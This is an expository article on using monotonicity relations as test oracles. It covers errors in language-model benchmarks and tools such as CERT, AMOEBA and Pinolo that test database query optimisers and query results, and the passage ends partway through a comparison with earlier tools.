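# Monotonicity relations as test oracles: from database query optimisers to language models

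## Testing without a known right answer

A monotonicity relation requires that when someone narrows a system's input, the output shrinks or stays the same. Suppose one database query fetches every bridge over the Danube that opened before 1900, and a second adds the condition that the bridge must stand in Budapest. If the second query returns more bridges than the first, the database system has a fault, and a tester can see this without knowing how many old bridges the Danube has. Engineers test database systems and search engines in this way. The same reasoning seems to carry over to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which people can question in ordinary English. How far it carries over is less clear, because English is less precise than a query language and a model's answers are less precise still.

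### Test oracles and reference answers

Every software test needs a test oracle, a procedure for deciding whether an output is acceptable. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to William Howden's work of 1978. The most familiar oracle is a reference answer, a known correct answer to compare with the output, but often nobody has one. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called some programs "non-testable" because people wrote them "in order to determine the answer in the first place". Chen and Tse (2021), in *New Visions on Metamorphic Testing*, also count a program as non-testable when an oracle exists but takes too long to apply. For example, a tester could confirm that a route planner has found the shortest route by comparing every possible route, but the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of junctions, as Chen, Kuo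 and colleagues point out in *Metamorphic Testing* (2018). Testers face the oracle problem when they have no oracle or cannot apply one in a reasonable time.

The lack of known right answers is a serious problem in testing language models. Developers mostly grade them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers, and someone has to spend time producing each answer. Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that this work becomes unmanageable because a model's failures can be sparse and can depend on small changes of wording, so testers may need millions of inputs to be confident in the model.

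Checking even a few thousand answers is a large job when the questions are hard. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to check all of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several models repeatedly tried to solve it, and a second group of experts weighed the evidence. Only 668 items passed unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs to the flawed items, and 1,143 repaired items passed a final review. The reviewers could not reach a verdict on the remaining 689, more than a quarter of the exam. The errors had also distorted models' scores. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the original question or answer had been wrong.

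Careful review at the outset does not always prevent this. SWE-bench is a benchmark of programming problems that uses a set of automatic checks in place of a reference answer. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes how three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems and 500 were kept. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them reliably. In February 2026 it reported that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had checks that rejected working solutions. Because of how the 138 were chosen, that rate is weak evidence about the rest, but it still amounts to about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, and its *Separating signal from noise* describes a similar audit of that benchmark.

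Other benchmarks have milder versions of this problem. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-centred model, cites estimates that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contain errors, and that at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong on average across ten standard test sets. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) compared the replies of 114 models and looked for items on which abler models disagreed with the reference answer more often than weaker ones did. They found that later benchmarks had copied some of the errors unchanged from older ones. In one item about Japanese business etiquette, the reply labelled as the better of two claims that custom expects women to take the lead in meetings. Of the 200 items that their method ranked as most suspect, 95% were judged to be mislabelled, though the judge was itself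 a language model summarising the opinions of other models. Some of the remaining items had no single best answer.

How often a reference answer is wrong depends heavily on the kind of question. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), a paper on Korean speech benchmarks, reports that a check of 4,308 English items before their transfer into Korean found 221 wrong reference answers. The error rate was one in a thousand in a set of reasoning puzzles but 134 in a thousand in Web Questions, a set of short factual questions, mainly because the question allowed several answers or the right answer had changed over time. Open factual questions are also the kind that ask for a list or a count.

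Many uses of language models have no benchmark. Terragni observes that a company that builds a product on a ready-made model never had to collect labelled examples for training, so it usually has none for testing either. If it hired people to write some, they might disagree about what a correct reply looks like.

### Metamorphic relations

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs when no oracle is available. They derived new tests from ones a program had already passed, which testers usually set aside as uninformative. One of their examples is a program that solves systems of linear equations. Given three particular equations, it returns the right solution. When the second and third equations are swapped, which cannot change the solution, the program reports that no solution exists. It has an error in the step that picks which equation to work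 with next, but the error did not affect the result for the original order. The obvious check, substituting the first solution back into the equations, would not have revealed the error because that solution was correct.

The sine function is a simple example of the same idea. In *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) ask whether −0.5365 is a correct value for sin(12), with the angle in radians. Few people could tell. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a tester can also run the program on π − 12, which is about −8.858, and check that the two outputs agree, apart from rounding. Here 12 is the source input and π − 12 is the follow-up input, which the tester derives from the source input by a chosen change. A program that mishandled the sign of negative inputs might return −0.5366 for the source input and 0.5366 for the follow-up, and the tester would know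 that it had a fault.

A metamorphic relation is a relation that must hold between a program's outputs for two or more related inputs. Chen and colleagues' 2018 review defines it as a necessary property of the function the program is meant to compute, involving more than one input. The rule that a sine lies between −1 and 1 is a useful check but not a metamorphic relation, because it concerns a single output. The method is limited because a program can satisfy a necessary property and still be wrong. For example, a program that returned 0 for every input would always pass the sine check.

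This approach scales well because a person has to devise each relation only once. A computer can then generate source inputs, transform them and compare the outputs for as many runs as the budget allows. Terragni's group has run about 560,000 such tests on three language models.

### Equality and monotonicity

Many of the relations that testers have tried on language models are equalities, like the sine relation. If someone paraphrases a question, the answer should stay the same. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, give the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative and should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label.

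Checking whether two outputs are the same is easy when there are only three possible labels, but not when the output is free text, because two replies can differ in every word and both be fine. Terragni's group used a second, smaller language model to score how similar two outputs were, and Terragni concedes that the score in effect became part of the oracle. Barr and colleagues note that equality alone is also usually not enough for systems that vary from run to run. For example, a model that counts 41 items in one reply and 42 in the next violates an equality relation even though the difference is small.

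A relation can instead be an inequality. Segura and colleagues illustrate this with a search engine, which should not find more pages when the user adds a keyword. Google returned "about" 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", so it passed. In their 2018 review, Chen and colleagues give a database example, a query that returns every record meeting at least one of several conditions. If the tester deletes a condition, the new result should be a subset of the old one.

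These are monotonicity relations. The corresponding rule for a language model is that narrowing a question should not make the numerical answer larger. Small variations in the answers pass as long as they don't reverse the order, and the tester doesn't have to judge whether two pieces of prose mean the same thing. However, the rule misses more errors. Replies of 41 to the broader question and 12 to the narrower one pass, and so would 400 and 12, whatever the true numbers are.

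To use a rule like this, the tester has to know that the second question is narrower than the first, and can use entailment to check. One statement entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. For example, "This bridge crosses the Danube in Budapest" entails "This bridge crosses the Danube", so anything in the true answer to "Which bridges cross the Danube in Budapest?" also belongs in the true answer to "Which bridges cross the Danube?" A change to a question that can only remove items from the true answer is a restriction. Entailment also works for other kinds of output, such as probabilities. A bridge is at least as likely to close for repairs at some time in the year as it is to close for repairs in March of that year.

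### What a violation proves

A violation is a pair of outputs that breaks the stated relation, and the argument that it reveals an error takes only a few lines. Write x for the source input and x′ for the restricted one, f for the true answer and P for the system's output. Because x′ is a restriction of x,

f(x′) ≤ f(x).

Suppose the tester observes P(x′) > P(x). If both outputs were correct, then P(x) = f(x) and P(x′) = f(x′), so P(x′) ≤ P(x), which contradicts the observation. At least one output is therefore wrong. The same proof works for lists with "is a subset of" in place of "≤", and a violation is then any item that appears in the second list but not in the first.

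The proof does not identify the wrong output. Say a model counts 6 old bridges on the whole Danube and 9 in Budapest. The true numbers might be 20 and 9, in which case the first reply is at fault, or 6 and 5, which would put the blame on the second. Both replies may be wrong. The size of the gap does carry some information, however. The difference between the outputs splits into three parts:

P(x′) − P(x) = [P(x′) − f(x′)] + [f(x′) − f(x)] + [f(x) − P(x)].

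The middle part is never positive, so the two errors must add up to at least the gap, which is 3 here. The errors are whole numbers, so at least one count is off by 2 or more.

All of this assumes that f exists, meaning that both questions have a true answer under the same reading. If "bridge" includes railway bridges in one reply but only road bridges in the other, two defensible answers can break the relation. A tester who reported that pair as a fault would be raising a false alarm, a violation that does not come from a fault in the system under test. The many underspecified items in Web Questions suggest that this is a practical concern.

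### Databases and language models under test

A database table is a grid. Each row describes one thing, here a bridge, and each column holds one property, such as the river the bridge crosses or the year it opened.

SQL is the standard language for querying such tables, and the WHERE part of a query gives the condition that a row must meet to enter the result:

```sql
SELECT name FROM bridges
WHERE river = 'Danube' AND opened < 1900;
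```

Adding `AND city = 'Budapest'` restricts the query. A JOIN combines two tables by pairing rows that match. If a second table lists cities, `JOIN cities ON bridges.city = cities.name` adds the details of each bridge's city, so the query can also select cities above a certain population. In an ordinary join, a bridge whose city is missing from the second table drops out of the result. But if the second table lists a city twice, each of that city's bridges appears twice. A join can therefore shorten or lengthen a result, so a tester cannot assume that adding one restricts the query without knowing something about the tables.

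An SQL query describes the rows the user wants but not how to find them. The query optimiser is the part of the database system that chooses a plan for finding them before the query runs, for instance which table to read first. To compare possible plans, it estimates how many rows each step will produce. The number of rows a query actually returns is its cardinality, and the optimiser's estimate of that number is the estimated cardinality. A bad estimate can make the query very slow but leaves the result correct, so a tester who checks only results will miss it. *CERT* (2023), a method for testing optimisers, applies the monotonicity relation to the estimates rather than to the results.

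A language model builds its reply piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Zheng and colleagues note that even when the software always takes the most probable piece, details of the implementation and the hardware can change the output.

A monotonicity test needs four things for either kind of system. The first is a way to restrict the input, which in SQL can be as simple as adding an AND condition and in English takes a judgement about meaning. The second is a predicted direction, which is not always downwards. If "Which towns have no old bridges?" becomes "Which towns have no old stone bridges?", the question covers fewer bridges, but the list of towns cannot get shorter, because "no" reverses the direction. The third is a way to compare the two outputs. Numbers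 can be compared directly, but lists of names can be compared only after the tester has decided which spellings refer to the same bridge. The fourth is a rule for what counts as a violation. For two exact row counts over unchanged data, a single extra row is enough. For a model that answers 6 on one run and 7 on the next, the tester has to decide beforehand how many runs to make and how large a gap to count.

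## Restricting a query to test a database's row estimates

Jinsheng Ba and Manuel Rigger built CERT (Cardinality Estimation Restriction Testing) to look for faults in a query optimiser's row estimates. The tool takes a query, narrows it, and checks that the estimated number of rows does not increase.

Users care about speed rather than estimates, but speed is hard to test directly. Nobody has a reference answer for how long a query should take, and the time varies with the hardware and the machine's other work. Estimates are much easier to get, because most database systems print them without running the query when the user puts EXPLAIN in front of it.

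Row estimates affect a query's speed mainly by influencing the order of joins. To combine tables A, B and C, the optimiser can join A to B and then add C, or start with B and C. It estimates the size of each intermediate result and looks for the order that requires the least work. Cockroach Labs' *Cost-Based Optimizer*, part of the manual for the database system CockroachDB, calls the number of rows the most important factor in the quality of a plan. Other factors also matter. Ba and Rigger examined six old performance problems in CockroachDB, MySQL and TiDB, and found that the fixes had changed the estimates in only three. In one of those three cases, MySQL had failed to use an index properly, and a query that should have taken 0.01 seconds took 3.02.

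### How CERT tests a pair of queries

CERT runs inside SQLancer, an existing tool for testing database systems. SQLancer creates tables, fills each with 100 INSERT statements, and generates a random query. CERT then runs ANALYZE, which refreshes the database system's statistics about the tables. Without this step, a strange estimate might only be the result of outdated statistics.

Next, CERT picks a part of the query at random and narrows it with one or more of 12 rules. It runs EXPLAIN on both versions to get their plans. A plan is a tree of operations, such as scanning a table or filtering rows, and each operation has its own row estimate. CERT uses the estimate at the root, which is for the whole query.

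CERT checks that the two plans have nearly the same shape before it compares their row estimates. It writes out each plan's tree as a list of operations and computes the edit distance between the lists, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. If the distance is more than 1, CERT drops the pair and starts again with a new query. Otherwise, it compares the estimates and reports a violation if the narrower query has the larger estimate. Ba and Rigger implemented the core of this method in about 200 lines of Java for each database system.

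### The twelve rules

Five of the rules replace one kind of join with another. Suppose a query matches a table of bridges with a table of cities by city name. An INNER JOIN returns only the matching pairs. A LEFT JOIN also returns each bridge whose city is missing from the second table, with blanks for the city's details. A RIGHT JOIN instead adds the cities without bridges, with blanks for the bridge's details, and a FULL JOIN adds the unmatched rows from both tables. A CROSS JOIN ignores the matching condition and pairs every bridge with every city.

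Suppose there are m bridges and n cities, with k matching pairs, u unmatched bridges and v unmatched cities. The five joins then return these numbers of rows:

- INNER: k
- LEFT: k + u
- RIGHT: k + v
- FULL: k + u + v
- CROSS: m × n

This gives the ordering that CERT relies on, INNER ≤ LEFT or RIGHT ≤ FULL ≤ CROSS. LEFT and RIGHT have no fixed order. The step from FULL to CROSS can fail for very small tables. If one table is empty, the CROSS JOIN returns nothing while the FULL JOIN still returns the other table's rows. Ba and Rigger therefore ensured that every table had at least one row, but that condition is slightly too weak. If one table contains a single bridge and the other a single city, and the two do not match, the FULL JOIN returns two rows and the CROSS JOIN returns one. The ordering holds once both tables have at least two rows, which 100 INSERT statements will nearly always ensure.

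The table below lists the rules and the number of distinct issues each one exposed in Ba and Rigger's tests. A and B stand for any conditions.

| Rule | Broader query | Narrower query | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LEFT JOIN | INNER JOIN | 1 |
| 2 | RIGHT JOIN | INNER JOIN | 2 |
| 3 | FULL JOIN | LEFT JOIN | 1 (with rule 5) |
| 4 | FULL JOIN | RIGHT JOIN | 0 |
| 5 | CROSS JOIN | FULL JOIN | 1 (with rule 3) |
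| 6 | SELECT ALL | SELECT DISTINCT | 1 |
| 7 | no GROUP BY | GROUP BY added | 1 |
| 8 | no HAVING | HAVING added | 2 |
| 9 | no WHERE | WHERE A | 3 |
| 10 | WHERE A | WHERE A AND B | 0 |
| 11 | WHERE A OR B | WHERE A | 2 |
| 12 | LIMIT 10 | LIMIT 5 | 0 |

DISTINCT removes duplicate rows, GROUP BY merges rows that share a value, HAVING filters the merged rows, and LIMIT caps the length of the result. Some of these rules depend on the rest of the query. For example, a query for the opening year of the newest bridge returns one row, but adding GROUP BY city makes it return one row per city. Rule 7 therefore holds only for queries that do not already reduce the table to a single value.

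### Two examples from CockroachDB

Ba and Rigger's main example uses two small tables. Call them a, which holds the numbers 1 to 13, and b, which holds five rows. CERT applied rule 1:

```sql
SELECT * FROM a LEFT JOIN b ON a.n < 1 OR a.n > 1;    -- 20 rows estimated
SELECT * FROM a INNER JOIN b ON a.n < 1 OR a.n > 1;   -- 60 rows estimated
```

The tables are small enough to work out the true counts by hand. The condition holds for every number in a except 1 and does not depend on b, so each of the other 12 numbers pairs with all five rows of b. The INNER JOIN therefore returns 60 rows, and the LEFT JOIN returns 61 because it also keeps the unmatched number 1. CockroachDB's estimate was exact for the narrower INNER JOIN but about a third of the true count for the broader LEFT JOIN.

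CERT could report the pair without this arithmetic. One plan was "cross join, scan, scan" and the other "cross join, filter, scan, scan", so the edit distance was 1 and the pair passed the shape check. The developers traced the fault to double-counting in how CockroachDB handled OR inside a join condition. After the repair, the estimate for the LEFT JOIN rose to 60, which is still one row short but satisfies the relation.

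The shape check exists because of pairs like this one. Table a has two rows and table b has four. CERT used rule 4 to turn a FULL JOIN into a RIGHT JOIN, and both queries had a WHERE condition on b alone. CockroachDB can apply this condition to b before the RIGHT JOIN, but it applied it after the FULL JOIN. Applying the condition early is called predicate pushdown, and here it saves work without changing the RIGHT JOIN's result.

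For this condition, CockroachDB assumed that a third of the rows would pass, and for both joins it added the sizes of the two inputs. The FULL JOIN plan gave (2 + 4) / 3 = 2 rows. The RIGHT JOIN plan filtered b first, leaving 4 / 3 or about 1 row, and then added the two rows of a to get 3. The estimate rose from 2 to 3 because the second plan applied the same rough assumption to b alone, before the addition. CockroachDB's developers don't consider such estimates comparable. Turning "filter, cross join, scan, scan" into "cross join, scan, filter, scan" requires deleting the filter and reinserting it further along, so the edit distance is 2 and CERT discards the pair.

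The check makes CERT miss any fault in the estimator that appears only alongside a change of plan. A real fault could easily appear this way, and the true row counts still obey the inequality when the plans differ.

### Why an estimate may break the rule

Narrowing a query cannot increase the true number of rows. This is a theorem about the query language, so checks on actual query results can rely on it. Estimates are only expected to follow the same rule. Suppose a query returns 100 rows and a narrower version returns 99, but the optimiser estimates 98 and 101. Both estimates are within about 2% of the true count, yet they violate the relation. The violation proves that at least one estimate is wrong, but estimates usually are, and developers may reasonably decide that there is nothing to fix.

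The developers of PostgreSQL, another widely used database system, decided that in October 2024. Tan's *BUG #18643* described a table of two numbers and a condition equivalent to "c0 equals itself", for which PostgreSQL estimated two rows. Adding "or c0 is greater than 4" made the query broader, but the estimate fell to one. Tom Lane, one of the developers, replied, "I don't see any particular bug here." PostgreSQL rewrites "c0 equals itself" as "c0 is not blank", which it can estimate more accurately, but only when the condition stands alone, not inside an OR. Checking inside every OR would slow planning, and Lane saw no reason to do that for queries that no sensible person would write. David Rowley, replying in the same thread (2024), agreed that PostgreSQL could do better but did not think the example justified much effort. Both plans consisted of a single table scan, so CERT's shape check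 would not have removed this pair.

The same kind of violation can lead the optimiser to choose a bad plan. Vondra (2023), in *Problems with estimating OR conditions, IS NULL on LEFT JOINs*, described a PostgreSQL database with a million orders, 100 of which had a matching row in a second table, such as a table of returns. PostgreSQL correctly estimated that a query for the orders without a match would return 999,900 rows. When Vondra added an OR condition that also let in five particular orders, the estimate dropped to 5, although the true number was still 999,900. With an estimate that low, the optimiser is likely to handle any further join with a nested loop, which works well for five rows but is very slow for a million because it searches the other table again for every row.

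In both cases, dropping one side of an OR raised the estimate, which violates rule 11. The cases differ in the size of the gap and in whether anyone would write such a query, but neither affects the result of a monotonicity test. Vondra also suggested using the relation to correct estimates. PostgreSQL could estimate the two conditions separately and never let the estimate for "A or B" fall below the larger of the two. The drawback is that the optimiser might have to repeat some of its planning for each condition.

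### What CERT found

Ba and Rigger ran CERT on MySQL, TiDB and CockroachDB and reported 14 problems, of which 13 were distinct and 12 were new. Of the 13 distinct problems, three were in MySQL, six in TiDB and four in CockroachDB. Developers fixed two, confirmed nine and put the other two aside for later.

One of the fixed issues had been known for about ten months. CockroachDB estimates the share of rows that satisfy "A or B" with the formula

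P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

which is correct as a piece of probability. But CERT found a pair in which the estimate for "A or B" was lower than the estimate for A alone. With this formula, that can only happen if the figure for "A and B" is larger than the figure for B, which is impossible for true shares. The error arose when A and B referred to the same table or column. CERT's small test case made the cause obvious, and a developer proposed a repair three days after receiving it.

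No developer rejected any of the reports as a false alarm, but Ba and Rigger chose which ones to send. CERT kept producing more than ten reports a minute, and they submitted only those that looked new, for instance because a different rule had exposed them, after reducing each to a minimal example. Confirmation also didn't always mean that developers had judged the problem important. In Ba (2022), *Bug #108851 Suspicious Estimated Rows by JOIN*, the estimate rose from 3 rows to 4 when the query gained a WHERE clause. MySQL's staff marked the report "Verified" but didn't say whether a one-row difference mattered or whether anyone would fix it. Morgan's *Bug #120712 Inconsistent EXPLAIN row estimation* reports the same kind of violation in a much later version, 9.7.0.

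Violations made up a small share of all tests. Ba and Rigger ran CERT on each system ten times for an hour and took the geometric mean of the violation rates, which was 0.28% for MySQL, 0.27% for TiDB and 0.05% for CockroachDB. A geometric mean gives less weight to runs with unusually high rates. Dividing MySQL's average of 30,841 violations by its average of 6,371,222 queries gives 0.48%. These systems therefore obey the relation more than 99.5% of the time, although nothing guarantees that they will, so a violation is unusual enough to be worth investigating. The violations are also repetitive. MySQL produced about 30,000 an hour, in which Ba and Rigger found three distinct issues.

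Ba and Rigger also tested CERT on the three historical problems whose repairs had changed the estimates, generating 10,000 random pairs from the queries in each report. In all three cases, some pair violated the relation before the repair and satisfied it afterwards. The MySQL index problem is an odd example, because the query asks for a maximum and returns a single row with or without a WHERE clause. Yet the estimate rose from 1 to 500,190 when CERT added the clause. The higher number must be the rows MySQL estimated it would read while running the query, so the test caught a bad choice of index rather than a bad estimate of the result.

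There is little evidence that repairs make queries faster. For each of the two fixed issues, Ba and Rigger timed one query before and after the repair, with ten runs each time. One query's running time fell from 399 to 321 milliseconds and the other's from 131 to 109, reductions of about 20% and 17%. They built both queries to involve the faulty estimates, so the gain for an ordinary workload could be much smaller. They could not measure the effect of the unfixed issues. They also point to earlier research in which a worse estimator sometimes led to faster queries because its errors cancelled out faults elsewhere in the optimiser.

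### AMOEBA and the equal-speed relation

AMOEBA, an earlier tool, tests speed directly. *Testing DBMS Performance with Mutations* (Liu and Arulraj, 2021) describes how it generates a query and then uses a set of 75 rules to rewrite it into others that must return the same rows. A good database system should take about the same time to run two equivalent queries, so AMOEBA reports a pair when one takes more than, say, twice as long as the other. It skips pairs with equal estimated costs, since the system has probably chosen the same plan for both, and it re-runs suspicious pairs several times in different orders to rule out temporary disturbances.

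In one PostgreSQL example, a query selected a column of unique values. Adding a GROUP BY on that column didn't change the result, because there were no duplicates to merge, but the running time rose from 25 to 72 milliseconds. The developers acknowledged that the optimiser had no rule for removing a redundant GROUP BY. In another case, CockroachDB took 13 seconds to run one version of a query and 9 milliseconds to run another. The part of CockroachDB that executes the slow version ignored the query's LIMIT and worked through a table of 10 million rows. A fault like this is in the plan's execution, so a test of row estimates could easily miss it.

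Liu and Arulraj reported 39 pairs of equivalent queries that ran at different speeds, 25 in CockroachDB and 14 in PostgreSQL. They say developers confirmed 14 of the 39 and fixed 4 of those. Ba and Rigger later counted only 6 confirmed reports, 5 of them fixed, and treated the rest as false alarms. That judgement is harsh, because developers may leave a genuine problem unconfirmed. But equal speed, like monotonicity of estimates, is only an expectation. An optimiser cannot recognise every pair of equivalent queries, and each extra rule it tries makes planning slower.

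On these counts, developers confirmed or fixed 11 of CERT's 13 issues (85%) and 6 of AMOEBA's 25 CockroachDB issues (24%). Ba and Rigger warn that the comparison is imperfect, since the tools look for different kinds of problem and CockroachDB is the only system that both can test. Developers confirmed or fixed 2 of CERT's 4 issues on CockroachDB, too small a sample to support much of a conclusion. CERT was clearly faster. In ten one-hour runs on CockroachDB, it averaged 714.54 tests a second to AMOEBA's 1.85, or 386 times as many, because it never had to execute a query. More tests don't necessarily find more faults, however, and AMOEBA's slow pairs are direct evidence of a delay that a user would notice.

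*Finding Performance Issues in Database Systems by Exploiting Dormant Code Paths* (Ba and Su, 2026) describes a method that alters the optimiser's code, reversing one yes/no decision at a time. If a query then runs much faster with the same result, the original decision was probably a poor one. The method found 21 new issues in four database systems, most of which neither CERT nor AMOEBA could detect. In one, which no row estimate would have revealed, PostgreSQL did not split a join across several processor cores, and reversing that decision cut the time from 266 to 130 milliseconds. The method requires the source code, whereas CERT only needs EXPLAIN.

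### Estimators that learn from data

The estimators in these systems mostly combine stored statistics using fixed formulas. Researchers have also trained machine-learning models to estimate row counts, and these models break the monotonicity relation much more easily. In *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2020) narrowed a condition from the range 320–800 to 340–740. The true number of rows fell, but the estimate from a model called LW-XGB rose by 60.8%.

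Wang and colleagues then checked five learned estimators against a few simple rules, and four of the five broke monotonicity. Three of those four, including LW-XGB, learn a direct mapping from the text of a query to a number, and nothing in their training enforces the rule that a narrower range must not give a larger number. The fourth, Naru, uses random sampling, so its estimates vary from run to run, and two of them can come out in the wrong order by chance. When the researchers gave it the same query 2,000 times, its estimates ranged from 0 to 5,992, while the true count was 1,036.

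DeepDB was the exception. It builds its estimates from simple histograms and combines them only by adding and multiplying. It also satisfied a stricter rule that Wang and colleagues call consistency, which says that when a range is split in two, the estimates for the parts should add up to the estimate for the whole. If no estimate is negative, consistency guarantees monotonicity for ranges, because the estimate for either part can't exceed the estimate for the whole.

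Yi, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *MonoM*, tried to train the relation into MSCN, a neural network that was one of the four estimators that had violated it. Using a film database, they built pairs of queries that differed in a single range, such as films made from 1880 to 1968 and films made from 1880 to 1967. Their MonoM score is the share of pairs in which the broader query's estimate is at least as large as the narrower query's. (The formula printed in the paper reverses the two queries.) The score can be computed without running the queries, because the ranges alone determine which estimate should be larger.

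The usual training goal for MSCN is a low Q-error, the factor by which an estimate misses the true count in either direction. An estimate of 20 or of 500 for a true count of 100 has a Q-error of 5. Yi and colleagues added a penalty for pairs in the wrong order. For a broader query a and a narrower query b, write w for the width of the range and e for the estimate. In one version, the penalty is

[S(D(w_a, w_b)) − S(D(e_a, e_b))]²,

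where D(x, y) = (x − y) / max(x, y) and S(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−cd)).

D is positive when its first argument is larger. With a large constant c, S maps positive numbers close to 1 and negative numbers close to 0. The range of a is wider, so the first term is about 1. If the estimates are in the right order, the second term is also about 1 and the penalty is about 0; if they are in the wrong order, the penalty is about 1. Two equal estimates give S(0) = ½ and a penalty of about ¼, even though a tie satisfies the relation, so training pushes the model towards a strict ordering. The parameter λ sets the weight of the average penalty relative to the Q-error.

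Yi and colleagues trained with 5,000 such pairs and tested on 90,028. The results were modest:

| Weight of the penalty (λ) | MonoM score | Median Q-error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.904 | 5.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.921 | 4.467 |
| 1 | 0.924 | 5.232 |
| 10 | 0.924 | 5.130 |

Without the penalty, MSCN put 9.6% of the pairs in the wrong order. That is at least 20 times the rate in any of the systems that CERT tested, although the tests were too different for a direct comparison. Many of CERT's restrictions alter the structure of a query, whereas moving the end of a range by a single year may hardly change the true count, so a small error in the estimates can reverse their order. The lightest penalty reduced the share to 7.9%, or about 7,100 pairs. Heavier penalties hardly improved on that, and with λ = 10 the penalty term did not fall during training.

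Enforcing the relation did not reduce accuracy much. With λ = 0.1 the median Q-error fell by 12.5%, which Yi and colleagues attribute to less overfitting to peculiarities of the training examples. But the 75th percentile rose from 14.0 to 15.1, so the worst quarter of the estimates became a little worse. With the heavier penalties the median rose by about 2.5% and 0.5%. For each λ, the paper reports the configuration with the best MonoM score out of eight, so part of the gain in that score may be luck.

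Monotonicity and accuracy are separate properties. A model that estimated 1,000 rows for every query would have a perfect MonoM score and be useless to an optimiser. Wang and colleagues found the learned estimators more accurate overall than the traditional ones, despite their illogical behaviour. Ba and Rigger think CERT could test learned estimators too, but doubt that it would find many fixable issues. In CockroachDB, a violation led developers to a particular mistake in the handling of OR, but a neural network has no such line of code to correct. Yi and colleagues tried further training on the relation itself, which removed only about a fifth of the violations at best.

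## Predicting how a change to a query alters its result

Unlike row estimates, query results must follow the monotonicity relation, so every violation is a fault, provided the second query is narrower than the first. This is easy to see when someone adds a condition to the end of a simple query, but harder when the change is inside a subquery (a query nested within another), because the surrounding parts can reverse its effect. For example, if a query selects the bridges that are not on a list of recent repairs, shortening the list makes the result longer. Pinolo and ValScope, two tools developed largely at Xiamen University, automatically work out whether a change narrows or widens the result.

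### Comparing the rows

*Pinolo* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that compares the rows themselves, not just their number. Every row of the narrower result must also appear in the broader one, at least as many times. This catches more faults than comparing counts. If the broader query returns 20 bridges and the narrower one returns 12, the counts look fine, but there is a fault if any of the 12 is missing from the 20.

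Pinolo fills small tables with random data, generates a random query and changes it with one or more of 25 rules. These are some of them:

| Part of the query | Broader | Narrower |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | SELECT | SELECT DISTINCT |
| Rows | A UNION ALL B | A UNION B |
| Rows | A UNION B | A INTERSECT B |
| Rows | A | A MINUS B |
| Condition | TRUE | p |
| Condition | p | FALSE |
| Comparison | a ≥ b | a = b |
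| Comparison | a > ANY (subquery) | a > ALL (subquery) |

UNION ALL combines two results, and UNION also removes duplicates. INTERSECT keeps the rows that are in both results, and MINUS keeps the rows of the first result that are not in the second. The comparison `a > ANY (subquery)` is true if a exceeds at least one value from the subquery, while `a > ALL (subquery)` requires a to exceed every value.

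To apply a rule deep inside a query, Pinolo first turns the query into a syntax tree, in which each operator sits above the parts it acts on. It starts at the top with a goal, either to narrow the whole query or to broaden it, and passes the goal down the tree. Most operators are order-preserving, so the goal stays the same. For instance, narrowing a WHERE condition narrows the query it belongs to. The goal flips when Pinolo passes through one of these order-reversing constructions:

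- NOT p
- p IS NOT TRUE
- A MINUS B, for a change to B
- a comparison with ALL (subquery), for a change to the subquery

ALL is on the list because each extra value in the subquery is one more value that the comparison has to satisfy.

Hao and colleagues work through a query that contains two of these constructions:

```sql
SELECT 1 FROM t1
WHERE NOT (d = ALL (SELECT c1 FROM t1));
```

Here d is a fixed date, which the original computes with the function FROM_DAYS. The query returns a 1 for each row of t1, unless every value in column c1 equals d, in which case it returns nothing.

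To narrow this query, Pinolo must make the WHERE condition harder to satisfy. Because of the NOT, the comparison inside it must become easier to satisfy, so Pinolo can replace the comparison with TRUE, change = to ≥, or change ALL to ANY. It can also narrow the subquery, because a comparison with ALL becomes easier to satisfy when the subquery returns fewer values. The NOT and the ALL each reverse the direction of the change, so narrowing the subquery narrows the whole query. If d were 2 and the subquery returned 2 and 3, the comparison would be false and the outer query would return its rows. If the narrowed subquery returned only 2, the comparison would be true and the outer query would return nothing.

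In the test, Pinolo changed = to ≥. MySQL's result for the narrower query was not included in its result for the original, and the developers confirmed this was a fault.

### Faults that equality relations miss

Hao and colleagues compared Pinolo with three earlier tools by Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su. *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis* (Rigger and Su, 2020) introduces one of them, PQS, which solves the oracle problem for a single row. PQS picks a row at random, generates a random condition and computes whether the condition is true, false or unknown for that row. A condition can be unknown because SQL marks missing values as NULL, and a comparison such as NULL > 4 is neither true nor false. If the condition is false, PQS puts NOT in front of it, and if it is unknown, PQS adds IS NULL. The resulting condition is true for the chosen row, so a query with that condition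 must return the row. PQS found a case in which SQLite had wrongly omitted such a row since 2013. But PQS cannot detect rows that should not be in the result, and its developers had to write their own version of each SQL operator.

The other two tools use equality relations. NoREC, from *Detecting Optimization Bugs in Database Engines via Non-Optimizing Reference Engine Construction* (2020), takes a query that selects the rows that satisfy a condition p and writes a second query that evaluates p on every row of the table. The optimiser can use shortcuts such as an index for the first query but not for the second. The number of rows in the first result should equal the number of times p is true in the second.

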